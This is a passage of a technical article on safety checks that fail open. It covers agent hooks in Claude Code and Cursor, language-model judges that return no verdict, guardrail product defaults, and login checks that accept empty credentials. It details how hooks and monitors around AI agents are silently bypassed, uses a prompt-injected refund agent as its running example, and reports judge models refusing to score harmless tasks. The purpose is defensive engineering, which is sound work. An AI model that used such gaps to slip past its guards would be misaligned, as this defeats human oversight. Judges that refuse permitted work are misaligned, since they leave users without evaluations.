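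Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents, runs hooks as callback functions inside the developer's program. By default, it treats a callback's timeout as a refusal. Anthropic explains that a callback that checks a prompt may be "acting as a policy gate that must not fail open". The same reasoning would apply to many of the scripts that Claude Code lets time out. If a callback fails in another way, the action runs unless the developer sets `onFailure` to `"block"`, an option that Anthropic added for callbacks on November 3, 2026. Strands Agents' `on_error` setting is stricter by default and doesn't let the tool run after an error.

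### A sample script with no file path

`onFailure` can't help when the script finishes normally without having checked anything. Anthropic publishes a sample hook, `protect-files.sh`, that stops Claude from editing sensitive files such as `.env`, which often holds passwords. Shortened, and without the message it prints when it blocks an edit, the script does this:

```bash
FILE_PATH=$(jq -r '.tool_input.file_path // empty')

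for name in .env package-lock.json .git/; do
  if [[ "$FILE_PATH" == *"$name"* ]]; then exit 2; fi
done

exit 0
```

`jq` is a small program that extracts fields from JSON, and `// empty` makes it print nothing if the field is absent or null. When the path is absent, the script runs as follows:

1. `jq` prints nothing, so `FILE_PATH` is an empty string.
2. The loop looks for each of the three patterns inside the empty string and finds none of them.
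3. The script reaches its last line and exits with 0.
4. Claude Code takes this as no objection and continues with the permission flow.

The script is a blocking rule, like the limit on refunds above $500. Leaving out `// empty` wouldn't help, because `jq` would print "null", which also matches none of the patterns.

The hook covers only the Edit and Write tools, which normally supply a path, so an absent path is unlikely unless someone extends the matcher to a tool that uses another field name. A missing `jq` is a more realistic cause. Without it, the line that reads the path produces an error message and an empty string, and the script continues to `exit 0`, leaving every protected file open to editing. Claude Code doesn't show the error message in the transcript because it treats exit code 0 as success.

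Anthropic suggests testing the hook by asking Claude to add a comment to `.env`. That would reveal a missing `jq`, but only on the computer running the test. Teams can share hooks by committing them to a project's repository, and a colleague who downloads the project may not have `jq`.

A presence test after that line repairs the script:

```bash
if [[ -z "$FILE_PATH" ]]; then
  echo "Blocked: no file path to check" >&2
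  exit 2
fi
```

This covers an absent, null or empty path, input that `jq` can't parse, and a missing `jq`, because each leaves `FILE_PATH` empty. It doesn't stop Claude from changing the files with shell commands, which this hook doesn't receive. Anthropic recommends deny rules and a sandbox to block those changes.

### Cursor's rules and `failClosed`

Cursor's hooks work in much the same way, and exit code 2 also blocks the action. According to Cursor's *Hooks*, a crash, a timeout or invalid JSON lets the action through unless the hook's author has set `failClosed` to true (the default is false). Cursor recommends turning it on for security-critical hooks that check MCP tools.

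The next table compares the two programs, assuming that a crashing hook prints nothing and that any Windows machine running Claude Code has Git Bash.

| What goes wrong | Claude Code | With `onFailure: "block"` | Cursor | With `failClosed: true` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The matcher misses the tool | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| The hook crashes with exit code 1 | Continues | Blocks | Continues | Blocks |
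| The hook times out | Continues | Blocks | Continues | Blocks |
| The hook exits with 0 and prints malformed JSON | Continues | Blocks | Continues | Blocks |
| A field is absent, and the script finds nothing to block | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |

The failures in the first and last rows need different repairs from the others because the agent program never detects them. Only the hook's author can correct the matcher or add a presence test to the script.

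Cursor's hook input normally leaves out some fields. When the agent calls an MCP tool, the input includes the command that launched the tool's server if the server runs on the user's computer, or the server's address if it is reached over the web. If the shop's hook recognises the refund server by its launch command and allows everything else, moving the server to the web would disable the check. Cursor tells hook authors to match on the `mcp_server_name` field, and to deny calls where the name is missing or unexpected if the hook allows whatever it doesn't recognise.

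A hook may also return `"ask"` to try to pass the decision to a person. Cursor honours this in its hooks for shell commands and MCP tools. In `preToolUse`, the general hook for all tools, Cursor accepts the value but doesn't enforce it. In a hook that checks new subagents, Cursor treats `"ask"` as a denial. An author who uses `"ask"` for requests with missing fields should check how Cursor handles it in that hook.

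Cursor's cloud agents don't run the hook for MCP tools or any hook from the user's home directory, and they run no hooks during early turns in a read-only environment. A refund limit that works on a developer's laptop could therefore be missing when the same project runs in the cloud, and `failClosed` would not block the refund because no hook has failed.

### A denial lost in malformed JSON

Users found several of these faults and reported them on Cursor's forum in 2026. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user of version 2.5.17 described a hook meant to stop the agent from running `git push`, which publishes code. The script recognised the command and printed a denial as JSON, including the text of the command to make the message helpful.

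This worked for a plain `git push`. But when the agent combined the push with a commit whose message contained quotation marks and line breaks, those characters made the JSON invalid. Cursor couldn't parse the reply, so it ignored the denial and allowed the push without a warning. The Rego rule that named the customer in its message had the same weakness.

The user worked around the problem by building the reply with `jq`, which escapes special characters. Exiting with code 2 would be simpler, because the refusal would no longer depend on the JSON. A Cursor staff member agreed that fail-open behaviour is "the wrong default" for security hooks and passed the report on. Staff still described failing open as expected behaviour when they replied to a later report about version 3.13.10.

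### A byte-order mark and a forgiving error handler

That later report, *On Windows, Cursor’s hook stdin JSON payload includes a UTF-8 BOM*, concerns the hook's input rather than its reply. Cursor used PowerShell, the Windows command shell, to pass the request to the hook, and PowerShell added a byte-order mark (BOM) in front of the JSON. A BOM is an invisible character that some Windows programs put at the start of a text. JavaScript's standard parser rejects JSON that begins with one.

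The reporter's script had an error handler for unreadable input:

```js
try { return JSON.parse(raw); } catch { return {}; }
```

When parsing failed, the handler returned an empty object. The rest of the script checked that object for a forbidden command, found none and allowed the action. This happened for every command on Windows, so the guard blocked nothing. The reporter first suspected that subagents were bypassing the hook, and found the cause only by logging the raw input. Cursor's staff confirmed the fault and said it also affected the example in Cursor's documentation.

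A second user reported the same fault in an August version of Cursor's command-line program, in *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*. The user had written hooks to keep the agent out of a private folder and set `failClosed` to true on all of them, but the agent read the folder anyway. The script denied access when the user ran it by hand with a sample request, so the user concluded that Cursor wasn't running the hooks.

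Staff replied that the hooks were running. The manual test had succeeded because its input had no byte-order mark. The hook caught its own error, returned a valid reply that allowed the action and exited normally, so Cursor could not distinguish its reply from a real decision. `failClosed` did not take effect because it applies when a hook crashes, times out or returns invalid JSON.

Staff had recommended `failClosed` in reply to the earlier report, calling it "the right call for guard hooks". That is good advice for a script that crashes on errors, but it couldn't have helped here because this script caught its errors. Without the error handler, the script would have crashed and the setting would have made Cursor block the action.

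The workaround from both threads removes the mark before parsing:

```js
const raw = readFileSync(0, "utf8").replace(/^\uFEFF/, "");
```

The second user confirmed that it worked and watched the agent fail to open the folder. It repairs one kind of malformed input, though. If the next fault cuts the JSON short, the handler will again return an empty object and the script will allow everything. Changing the handler protects against both:

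```js
try { return JSON.parse(raw); } catch { process.exit(2); }
```

### A null reply that changed meaning

In *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, a user complained that Cursor had started to fail closed. The user's hook returned null when it had no objection, and earlier versions of Cursor treated this as permission. Version 3.4.17, built in May 2026, marked the reply as invalid and blocked the action. The user called Cursor unusable.

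Staff called this a bug and said Cursor should treat null the same as empty output, which means no objection. They advised returning an empty object, `{}`, or an explicit `"permission": "allow"` until a fix arrived.

Treating null as no objection suits this user, who intended null to mean that. But a script can also return null because it never set a decision, perhaps after a failed lookup, and Cursor would then allow an unchecked action. A hook that always returns an explicit `"allow"` or `"deny"` avoids the ambiguity, and its behaviour doesn't change when the vendor reinterprets null.

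Claude Code handles a null reply differently depending on whether the hook is a script or a web service. If a script prints null and exits with 0, Claude Code treats the output as plain text and continues, even with `onFailure` set to `"block"`. If a web service returns null, Claude Code treats the reply as a failure because the body isn't a JSON object, and the same setting blocks the call. A team that moves its refund hook from a web service to a script could therefore start allowing refunds that it used to block, even if the settings and the hook's reply stay the same.

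## Classifiers and language-model judges that return no verdict

Some rules can't be checked by comparing two numbers, as a refund limit can. Suppose the shop also wants to stop a refund when text hidden in a customer's email has manipulated the agent into requesting it. An `if` statement can't recognise manipulation, so the guard calls a model and parses its reply, which may contain no verdict.

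### From a reply to a verdict

The model is either a classifier, trained to sort text into fixed categories, or a judge, a general language model that follows written instructions. A check has four steps:

1. The guard sends the tool call to the model, often with the conversation that led to it.
2. The model returns a reply, such as "safe" or "unsafe".
3. A parser turns the reply into a verdict.
4. The caller runs the tool or stops it.

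The shop could write the last two steps in either of these ways:

```js
// Blocking rule
if (reply.includes("unsafe")) refuse(request);
else pay(request);

// Granting rule
if (reply === "safe") pay(request);
else refuse(request);
```

| Reply | Blocking rule | Granting rule |
|---|---|---|
| `safe` | Refund proceeds | Refund proceeds |
| `unsafe` | Guard stops it | Guard stops it |
| Empty | Refund proceeds | Guard stops it |
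| `The email tells the agent to` (cut off) | Refund proceeds | Guard stops it |
| `I can't help with that.` | Refund proceeds | Guard stops it |
| `UNSAFE` | Refund proceeds | Guard stops it |
| `Safe.` | Refund proceeds | Guard stops it |

A rule that blocks only when the reply contains "unsafe" allows the action when the reply is empty. A rule that allows the action only when the reply is exactly `safe` blocks it in that case, but it also wrongly blocks `Safe.` because of the capital letter and the full stop. Real models do stray from the required format. *ThinkGuard* (2025) shows older guard models repeating a label several times or adding unrelated political text.

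A developer who gets complaints about these refusals might loosen the test to `reply.includes("safe")`. That would be much worse, because "unsafe" contains "safe" and the guard would permit everything the model flagged. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes the same mistake in a research project. The project's parser looked for CORRECT before INCORRECT, so it read every INCORRECT as CORRECT and gave a small model a perfect score on trivia questions. The researchers noticed only because they had read transcripts containing wrong answers.

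Some guards compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two labels as its next word, instead of reading the text it generates. In *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), one guard model put two line breaks before its verdict. Neither label had much probability at the first position, so reading the probabilities there gave a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything. The researchers now check that a verdict is present by adding the probabilities of the two labels, and they treat a total well below one as a format failure.

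The code that calls a guard can also lose its verdict. Matsuzaki's *Securing AI agents* gives sample code for an agent that uses a guard from the monitoring company Datadog. The agent stops if the guard returns DENY or ABORT and continues on any other value. If an evaluation fails, the tool will therefore run unless the function that calls the guard returns one of those two words or raises an error.

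### How often judges return nothing usable

Researchers often use language-model judges to score other models' answers, and several have reported how often those judges returned no verdict. None of the figures below comes from a deployed guard, which would have different prompts and time limits.

Truncation is a risk when a judge explains its reasoning before giving its verdict. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had two models compare pairs of answers to 80 prompts, in both orders and ten times each. About 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies had no readable verdict because they reached the limit of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) first. Almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's replies lacked one. Ayyagari had given Gemini the smallest possible reasoning budget and thinks a normal one would probably have prevented the problem. In the main study, the cloud service forced each reply into a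 fixed structure with a verdict field, and at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark.

A judge told to reply in a fixed format may still return no verdict. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) asked eight judges to list the errors in code comments, rate the comments' quality, and reply in JSON. One model, gpt-oss-20b, returned unparseable replies to more than 20% of prompts. Qwen3 VL 235B usually returned valid JSON, but when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, the fields were empty in over 60% of its Polish replies and over 80% of its Dutch ones.

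A guard that permits an action when the list of violations is empty would pass all of those replies. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a guard that looks for sensitive data in the prompts developers send to coding agents. Its list of categories is also empty when it allows a prompt, but the guard requires an explicit decision as well and blocks the prompt if that decision is missing or unrecognised.

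A judge may also refuse to give a verdict. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which tested how models respond to harmful requests in English and Somali, the judge declined 34 of 800 items (4.25%), and a native speaker labelled them by hand. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that Claude declined to score two of six safety questions, whatever the tested model had answered. The software averaged the other four, and the original report didn't mention that two scores were missing. Refusals are a particular problem for guards because the harmful text a guard most needs to catch is more likely to trigger them.

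Judges can also fail to return a verdict on harmless text. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on four tasks with one-word or one-number answers, and counted refusals separately from malformed replies. In most combinations of judge and task, less than 1% of replies were malformed, and there were almost no refusals. But when a Claude Sonnet model had to pick the more relevant of two passages from a COVID-19 collection, it refused 24.7% of the time and gave a malformed reply another 22.4%. The same model refused none of the factual questions and gave malformed replies to 0.8% of them. A judge's good record on one task therefore doesn't guarantee that it will return verdicts on another.

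However often verdicts are missing, someone has to decide how to count them. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort 4,065 responses that an earlier check had marked as refusals. About 4% of the judge's replies were empty, and the researchers filed those responses under "other". A manual review suggested that most of the "other" category belonged under safety refusals, so the fallback label was often wrong. Such errors make a study's table slightly inaccurate, but a guard's fallback label determines whether the refund goes through.

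Retrying helps with some of these failures. The judges in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which include GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, get up to three attempts when a request fails or the judgment is invalid. If each attempt failed independently 24% of the time, all three would fail only 1.4% of the time (0.24³). But the failures aren't independent. One of Ayyagari's items failed in all ten runs, which would happen less than once in a million items by chance. Claude's refusals in the Manacá study depended on the question, so retrying would probably bring another refusal. The guard still needs a rule for what to do if the last attempt fails.

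### Defaults when the check can't run

Sometimes the model never replies, because the service is down or too slow. Six evaluations in Matsuzaki's demonstration each took about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds, so a one-second limit would have cut off all of them. PolicyGuard waits 10 seconds by default and then blocks.

Commercial products differ more. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* covers Azure OpenAI, a cloud service that runs OpenAI's models behind a set of classifiers. OpenAI's *Quickstart* documents Guardrails, a library that adds checks to model calls. AISIX's *Guardrail Behavior* describes a gateway between applications and models. Ruby AI Agents' *Guardrails* belongs to an agent framework from the software company Chatwoot. ByteChef makes a workflow automation platform.

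| Product | Default when a check can't run | How the failure is reported | How to change the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | The request completes unfiltered | Status 200, with an error inside `content_filter_results` | No setting in Microsoft's overview, so the caller must look for the error |
| OpenAI Guardrails | The call continues | `tripwire_triggered=False` | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` |
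| Ruby AI Agents | The framework skips the guard | An entry in the log | `strict: true` |
| AISIX, since version 0.11.0 | The gateway blocks the traffic | Status 422, with the cause in the message | `fail_open: true` for requests, usually `output_fail_open: true` for responses |
| ByteChef | The platform blocks the request | An "execution failure" entry in the blocked response | No fail-open mode |

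OpenAI calls its default "Fail-Safe Mode", although it does the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults". OpenAI gives an invalid model name as its example of a failure. With a misspelled name, the guard would fail on every request and return `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same value it returns for harmless text. The TypeScript version has the same default. Mend's *error handling* documents a similar library from another company. That library also continues by default but adds `execution_failed=True` to the result, so a caller that checks this field can stop the action.

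In Ruby AI Agents, `strict: true` aborts the run if a guard raises an error. It doesn't cover a guard that finishes without a verdict, because the framework treats `nil`, Ruby's null, as a pass. Suppose the shop's guard ends like this:

```ruby
verdict = ask_judge(content)
GuardResult.tripwire(message: "Unsafe") if verdict == "unsafe"
```

If the verdict is empty, the condition is false and the method returns `nil`, so the run continues even in strict mode. Replacing the condition with `unless verdict == "safe"` fixes this. ByteChef avoids the problem by treating a reply it can't parse or a confidence score outside 0 to 1 as an execution failure, which blocks the request.

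AISIX used to fail open by default, so upgrading can change what a guard does. If a configuration file doesn't set `fail_open` for a guard, that guard now blocks requests when its outside service is unreachable. Guards that look for keywords or personal data may become more permissive, because older versions ignored `fail_open: true` on them, while the setting now lets through any content that the gateway can't read. In monitor mode, which is for trying out a guard before enforcing it, an unreachable service never blocks a request, even with `fail_open: false`.

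When AISIX lets traffic past a failed check, it records the reason, such as `lakera_timeout`, in the request's usage record and adds to a count of bypasses. Operators can set an alert on that count, which makes the count more useful than a log line.

### An Azure error under a different name

Azure reports a skipped check inside an otherwise normal response. The status is 200, and the model's stop reason is an ordinary value such as "stop" or "length". Microsoft advises callers to confirm that `content_filter_results` contains no error.

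That advice would have failed for a user who posted a response from January 2025 in a thread listed on Microsoft Tech Community's *content filter* page. The user had put a Cantonese term for self-harm on a blocklist. Azure blocked the term in prompts but not in the model's answers, and the response showed why. It had two fields for the filter's results:

| Field in the response | What it held |
|---|---|
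| `content_filter_result` | An error reporting that Azure had not filtered the answer |
| `content_filter_results` | An empty object |

The two names differ by one letter. The error is under the singular name, which *Content filtering*, an older version of Microsoft's documentation, told callers to check. A program that follows the current advice reads the plural name, finds an empty object with no error, and displays the unfiltered answer.

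A caller can avoid depending on the error's location by requiring evidence that the filter ran:

```js
const r = choice.content_filter_results;
const needed = ["hate", "sexual", "violence", "self_harm"];

if (needed.every(c => r?.[c]?.filtered === false)) show(choice);
else withhold(choice);
```

An empty object fails this test because it has no result for any category. `every` is safe here because the program supplies the list of categories, so the list is never empty. Someone with a blocklist would add `custom_blocklists` to the list. The test requires Azure to return results even for answers that passed the filter, which it does from API version 2024-02-01 onwards, according to Microsoft's older page.

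### Content the guard never receives

None of these settings helps if the content never reaches the guard. AISIX, for example, screens chat messages but applies no guardrails to its Files routes, which handle file uploads and downloads. A customer's card number that a guard would block in a message therefore passes through in an uploaded file, even with `fail_open: false`.

AISIX's telemetry doesn't show that file requests went unchecked. AISIX leaves the guardrail fields in the usage record empty for these requests, and warns that an empty field doesn't confirm coverage. The bypass count doesn't show the gap either, because no check ran that could have failed. AISIX tells customers to screen files before they reach the gateway.

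Other gaps in AISIX depend on what the operator attaches a guard to:

- A guard attached to a model never inspects tool calls made through MCP. The shop's refund tool needs a guard attached to its MCP server or to the whole environment.
- If a model belongs to a group and the application addresses the group, guards attached to the individual model don't run.
- A guard attached to nothing checks nothing. This can happen when someone deletes the model it was attached to, and AISIX logs a single warning.

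Azure's filter doesn't cover audio models such as Whisper. A shop that transcribes customers' phone calls with Whisper would have to send the transcript through another check before giving it to the agent.

A guard may also receive the tool call without the conversation that explains it. Matsuzaki points out that in Amazon Bedrock Agents, where AWS runs the agent's main loop, a guard in the developer's tool code receives only the current call's parameters. For the shop, these would be an order number and an amount, which look the same whether the refund came from the customer's request or a hidden instruction. The judge could return a valid "safe" without having received the email. Matsuzaki suggests that developers instead run the loop themselves and check each tool call, along with the full conversation, before the tool runs.

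## Login and token checks that accepted empty credentials

Even if the shop's guard applies every limit correctly, a stranger can still get paid if the login check in front of it accepts an empty credential. A credential is whatever proves a requester's identity, such as a password or a signed token. In each of the following cases, a check ran but passed because something it needed was absent, empty or zero. The older faults have had fixes for years.

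### Zero characters compared in Intel AMT

Intel Active Management Technology (AMT) lets a company's technicians control its computers remotely, even when the machines are switched off but plugged in. Its administrator account uses digest authentication, which keeps the password itself off the network:

1. The server sends a challenge, which is a fresh string of characters.
2. The browser combines the challenge with the password and returns a hash, a fixed-length code computed from both.
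3. The server computes the hash it expects and compares the two.

The security company Embedi found a fault in the third step in February 2017 and described it in *Silent Bob is Silent*. Slightly simplified, the comparison was:

```c
if (strncmp(computed_response, user_response, response_length)) refuse();
```

The C function `strncmp` compares two strings up to a given number of characters and returns zero if they match. The program should have passed it the length of the hash that the server computed, but passed the length of the user's response instead. When the response was empty, `strncmp` compared no characters and returned zero, so the program accepted the login, which is another case of vacuous truth because there were no characters that could differ.

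Researchers at the security company Tenable found the fault independently after reading Intel's advisory, because they had once reported a similar comparison in another product. Tenable's *Rediscovering the Intel AMT Vulnerability* reports that part of the correct hash was also enough to log in. Refusing empty responses would therefore not have fixed the check, because the hash consists of hexadecimal digits and a one-digit response would still have been right one time in 16. Comparing the full length of the computed hash blocks both empty and partial responses.

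Intel (2017) rated the fault critical and listed firmware versions from 6.x to 11.6 as affected. Consumer PCs with consumer firmware did not have it.

### LDAP binds with an empty password

Many organisations keep their user accounts in a central directory, which other programs reach through the Lightweight Directory Access Protocol (LDAP). A program can check a password by sending it and the user's name to the directory in a request called a bind. If the directory returns "success", the program lets the user in.

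Harrison (2006), in *RFC 4513*, the internet standard for LDAP authentication, defines what a simple bind means for each combination of name and password:

| Name | Password | Result of the bind |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | An anonymous session |
| Given | Empty | An anonymous session, with the name kept only for logs |
| Given | Given | A session as that user, if the password is correct |
| Empty | Given | Undefined |

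Binds with a username but an empty password caused the trouble. A directory that accepts such a bind returns "success", meaning that it has opened an anonymous session. A program that takes "success" to mean the password was correct then logs the user in under the name they typed. The directory itself exposes no additional data, because an anonymous session has only the access that the directory grants to everyone.

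Harrison writes that clients "can (and frequently do)" misuse this kind of bind. Under the standard, login forms should reject an empty password, and programs that rely on a bind for access decisions should verify that the password wasn't empty. Servers should refuse these binds by default with the code `unwillingToPerform`. The rule for servers is a SHOULD, which in internet standards allows exceptions, so a program can't assume that every directory follows it.

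An earlier version of the LDAP standard, RFC 2251, allowed an anonymous bind to include a name, and Ping Identity, which sells directory software, blames this for many security problems. A message from the time in the OpenLDAP mailing-list archive reports disagreement over the wording and what such a bind meant, and discusses a conformance test that sent a name with a null password and expected "success". Servers now generally refuse a bind with a name but no password by default, according to Apache Directory's *Unauthenticated Authentication*.

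### Tokens with the algorithm set to "none"

After a user logs in, many websites issue a JSON Web Token (JWT), which the browser sends with each later request. The token has a header, a payload that identifies the user, and a signature that shows who issued it. The header specifies the signature algorithm. One permitted value is "none", intended for tokens that something else already protects.

A server usually checks a token by calling a library function such as `verify(token, key)`, and a developer who supplies a key expects the function to check a signature. But Spilman (2015) reported in *Signature Bypass in several JSON Web Token Libraries (CVEs Needed?)* that several libraries returned success for a token marked "none" even when they had received a key. They relied on the token's header, which indicated that there was no signature to check, and nothing else in the function caused it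 to reject the token.

Accepting empty credentials let the requester decide whether to supply any proof, as in the attribute-hiding attacks that Crampton and Morisset described. Tim McLean found this fault and a related one. In *Critical vulnerabilities in JSON Web Token libraries* (McLean, 2015), he told users of five libraries to upgrade, including `node-jsonwebtoken` for Node.js and `pyjwt` for Python.

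Threatpost, a security news site, reported that the Python library's fix was a list of allowed algorithms. The server's developer chooses the list, so a token no longer determines whether it is checked. The login company Auth0 fixed its Node.js library in version 4.2.2. Connect2id, which maintains a Java library, gives unsigned and signed tokens separate types so a developer can't mistake one for the other.

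### All-zero signatures in Java

Java had a fault in the signature check itself. The Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA) produces a signature of two numbers, *r* and *s*. To verify one, a program uses the message's hash *z*, the signer's public key *Q*, a fixed point *G* on the curve and a large prime *n*:

1. Check that *r* and *s* are both between 1 and *n* − 1.
2. Compute *w*, the inverse of *s*, which is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *s* modulo *n*.
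3. Compute the point *P* = (*zw*)*G* + (*rw*)*Q*.
4. Accept the signature if the x-coordinate of *P* equals *r*, modulo *n*.

Java omitted the first step. Zero has no inverse, but some methods of computing inverses return zero for it. A common one raises *s* to the power *n* − 2, which gives the correct inverse for every *s* from 1 to *n* − 1 and gives 0 when *s* is 0. If both numbers in the signature are zero, *w* is then zero, and so are both multipliers in the third step, so the message and the key no longer affect the result. Java ended up comparing zero with zero, as Böck explains in a cryptography newsletter.

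The security researcher Neil Madden discovered this fault in November 2021, and Oracle released a fix on 19 April 2022, according to Connect2id's *CVE-2022-21449*. It affected Java 15 to 18. Packet Storm's *Major Cryptography Blunder In Java Enables Psychic Paper Forgeries* quotes Madden's warning that it undermined signed tokens and WebAuthn, a standard for logging in with a security key. Its official severity was 7.5 out of 10, but Madden would have given it a 10 because so many kinds of software relied on these signatures. His rating seems fairer for a server that uses ECDSA to identify people, since passing the check didn't prove who someone was.

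Unlike a missing password, the two zeros are ordinary values of the right type, so a presence test accepts them. Connect2id had thought its library protected users on vulnerable versions of Java, because a conversion step rejected harmful signatures before they reached Java. It later found that the step caught only the case where both numbers were zero and let other harmful values through. The range check in the algorithm's first step is a better fix than a special rule for zero because it has an upper limit as well as a lower one.

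### Two components in F5 BIG-IP

F5's BIG-IP devices manage the traffic to a company's servers, and administrators can control them through a web interface called iControl REST. Two programs handled each request to it, a front server and an application behind it. They divided the work of authentication according to whether the request had a token in its header:

| Token header | Front server | Application |
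|---|---|---|
| Present | Leaves the check to the application | Checks the token |
| Absent | Checks the password | Relies on the front server's check |

Each row is safe if both programs receive the same request. CVE-2022-1388 arose when the header carrying the token was lost between them. The front server detected a token and left it for the application to check, but the application received no token and proceeded as if the front server had already done the check. Wiz's *CVE-2022-1388* explains that the application then treated an outside request as a local administrator's.

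F5 published its advisory on 4 May 2022. Rapid7, a security company, gives the severity as 9.8 and lists patches for versions 13.1 to 16.1. F5 did not patch versions 11.6 and 12.1, so users of those versions had to upgrade to a newer one or restrict access to the interface.

Testing either program alone might not have revealed this problem. In a more robust design, the front server deletes any identity information that arrives from outside and adds its own record of whom it authenticated. The application can then refuse any request without that record, instead of treating a missing token as a sign that another program has already done the check.

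### Google's MCP Toolbox

MCP Toolbox for Databases is a Google program that gives agents access to databases through MCP. In 2026 it had several faults of this kind. One of its login methods sends the requester's token to an authorization server, which replies with a JSON description of the token. The reply's `active` field shows whether the token is currently valid.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-11717* (2026), the Toolbox refused a token only if `active` was present and false:

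| `active` in the reply | Toolbox before 1.4.0 | A check that requires `true` |
|---|---|---|
| `true` | Accepts the token | Accepts the token |
| `false` | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| Absent or null | Accepts it | Refuses it |

The Toolbox is written in Go, and its developers had stored the `active` field as a pointer to a boolean, which can represent true, false or a missing value (nil, Go's null). The condition treated a missing value as permission. An ordinary Go boolean starts as false, so the test "refuse if not active" would have rejected a reply with no `active` field.

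A second fault concerned the issuer, the organisation that created the token. OSV's *CVE-2026-11718* (2026) shows that the Toolbox compared the issuer in the reply with the one in its own settings only if both were present, so it skipped the comparison when the reply had no issuer.

Google scored both faults 9.3 out of 10, but they occur under different conditions. *RFC 7662* (Richer, 2015), the standard for these replies, requires `active` but makes the issuer optional. The first fault therefore needs an authorization server that breaks the standard, while a server that follows it can trigger the second by omitting the issuer. Under the RFC, however, a true `active` generally means that the same server issued the token, so skipping the issuer check probably matters most where one server answers queries about tokens from several issuers.

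Version 1.4.0, released on 4 June, fixed both. Its release notes, in NewReleases' *github googleapis/mcp-toolbox v1.4.0* (2026), include a change that requires an issuer to be present. The release also moved the check on tokens' scopes, which limit the tools a user may call, into one place. According to GitLab, this was necessary because only the newest version of the protocol handler had the check, and a request with no version header went to the oldest.

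The new release also had a fault. A token's audience is the application it was issued for, and a server should refuse tokens meant for other applications. OSV's *CVE-2026-14541* (2026) reports that if the owner enabled Google login without naming an audience or client, version 1.4.0 skipped this check for one type of token and accepted valid Google tokens issued for unrelated applications. The missing value was in the owner's settings, as with the empty allowlists in OpenClaw and sandbox-runtime (CVE-2025-66479), so checking the token for missing fields would not have prevented this.

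### Two smaller agent-tool servers

The package `meta-ads-mcp` lets agents manage advertising accounts at Meta. Its HTTP server checked for two tokens, one identifying the user and one for a supplementary service, and refused a request only if both were missing. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3484* (2026), if a request had only the supplementary token, the server accepted it without validating that token. Because there was no user token, the code that called Meta fell back to the operator's own token, and the tools ran with the operator's access.

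The flaw affected operators who ran the server over HTTP with their Meta token in its settings, which was the recommended production setup. It didn't affect the default mode, in which the agent and server communicate on the same computer. The advisory proposes requiring the user's token whatever else the request contains, and it lists version 1.0.115 as fixed.

The fallback resembles the fault in BIG-IP. The first piece of code accepted a missing user token because another token was present, and a later piece treated the request as coming from the operator. Falling back to the operator's token is convenient for someone who runs the server alone on a laptop, but on a shared server it gives an unidentified caller the operator's identity.

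PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, had a token check that searched a store of issued tokens and returned true if it found no match, according to Corgea's *PraisonAI Has Authentication Bypass via OAuthManager.validate_token()*. The store was empty by default, so the server accepted any token. Even when the store held tokens, the function accepted any token missing from it, although it rejected stored tokens that had expired. Returning false when the search finds no match would fix the check.

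### Which faults a presence test would fix

Developers often respond to such a report by rejecting empty credentials. That works for some of these faults and leaves others open:

| Case | Why the check passed | Does rejecting a missing or empty value fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intel AMT | It compared zero characters | No, a partial hash still passes |
| LDAP | "Success" meant an anonymous session | Yes, if the program tests the password before the bind |
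| Tokens marked "none" | The token made its own signature optional | No, the library still doesn't verify whatever is in the signature field |
| Java ECDSA | The calculation reduced to zero equals zero | No, both numbers are present |
| F5 BIG-IP | Each program left the check to the other | Only by also refusing users whose password the front server checked |
| MCP Toolbox, `active` | The check applied only to a field that was present | Yes |
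| `meta-ads-mcp` | An unchecked token stood in for the user's | Yes, if the test is on the user's token |
| PraisonAI | An unsuccessful search counted as valid | No, the token is present and the store is empty |

The damage also depends on the identity the system assigns when proof of identity is missing. An LDAP directory treats the requester as anonymous, which is harmless until another program misreads the result. BIG-IP assigned an administrator's identity, and `meta-ads-mcp` assigned the operator's. A system that must continue without proof should give the requester the least access possible and include the assigned identity when it reports success.

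### Why nobody can count these faults from advisories

Official descriptions often omit the cause. Intel's advisory calls the AMT fault an "escalation of privilege", and NVD's entry for CVE-2022-1388 states only that "undisclosed requests may bypass" authentication on BIG-IP. Vendors have a good reason to be vague while customers are still installing a fix, but a search of the database years later for empty or missing credentials will find neither record.

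The categories don't help much either. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, filed the AMT fault under "Improper Access Control". GCVE (2022) lists BIG-IP under "Missing Authentication for Critical Function", although it had an authentication check. Google chose "Improper Authentication" for the Toolbox. As with the OpenClaw records, none of these is filed under CWE-636.

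Even with perfect labels, we could count only the faults that someone found and published. A company that discovers an empty-password fault in its own payroll program will usually fix it without issuing an advisory, so the LDAP problem could be widespread and leave few records. Harrison bases "frequently" on operational experience and gives no figure. Several advisories about one product may only mean that people examined it closely, so the Toolbox's advisories in 2026 don't show that it was less safe than a server with none.

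It is also hard to tell how many vulnerable copies remain in use. PentesterLab's *The State of JWT Libraries on JWT.io* (2025) found that many token libraries on a popular list were outdated or unmaintained. Faults are more likely to remain in such libraries, but an old library isn't necessarily vulnerable. To estimate how common these faults are, researchers would need to sample login checks without regard to past reports and test each one with the credential removed.

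## What refusing on every failure costs

Most of the repairs described so far make a guard refuse when it can't finish its check. A refund guard that does this during a fault stops refunds, which is a nuisance. The best argument for failing open is that a guard in the path of every action would stop everything, including harmless work and sometimes the work needed to repair the guard.

### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

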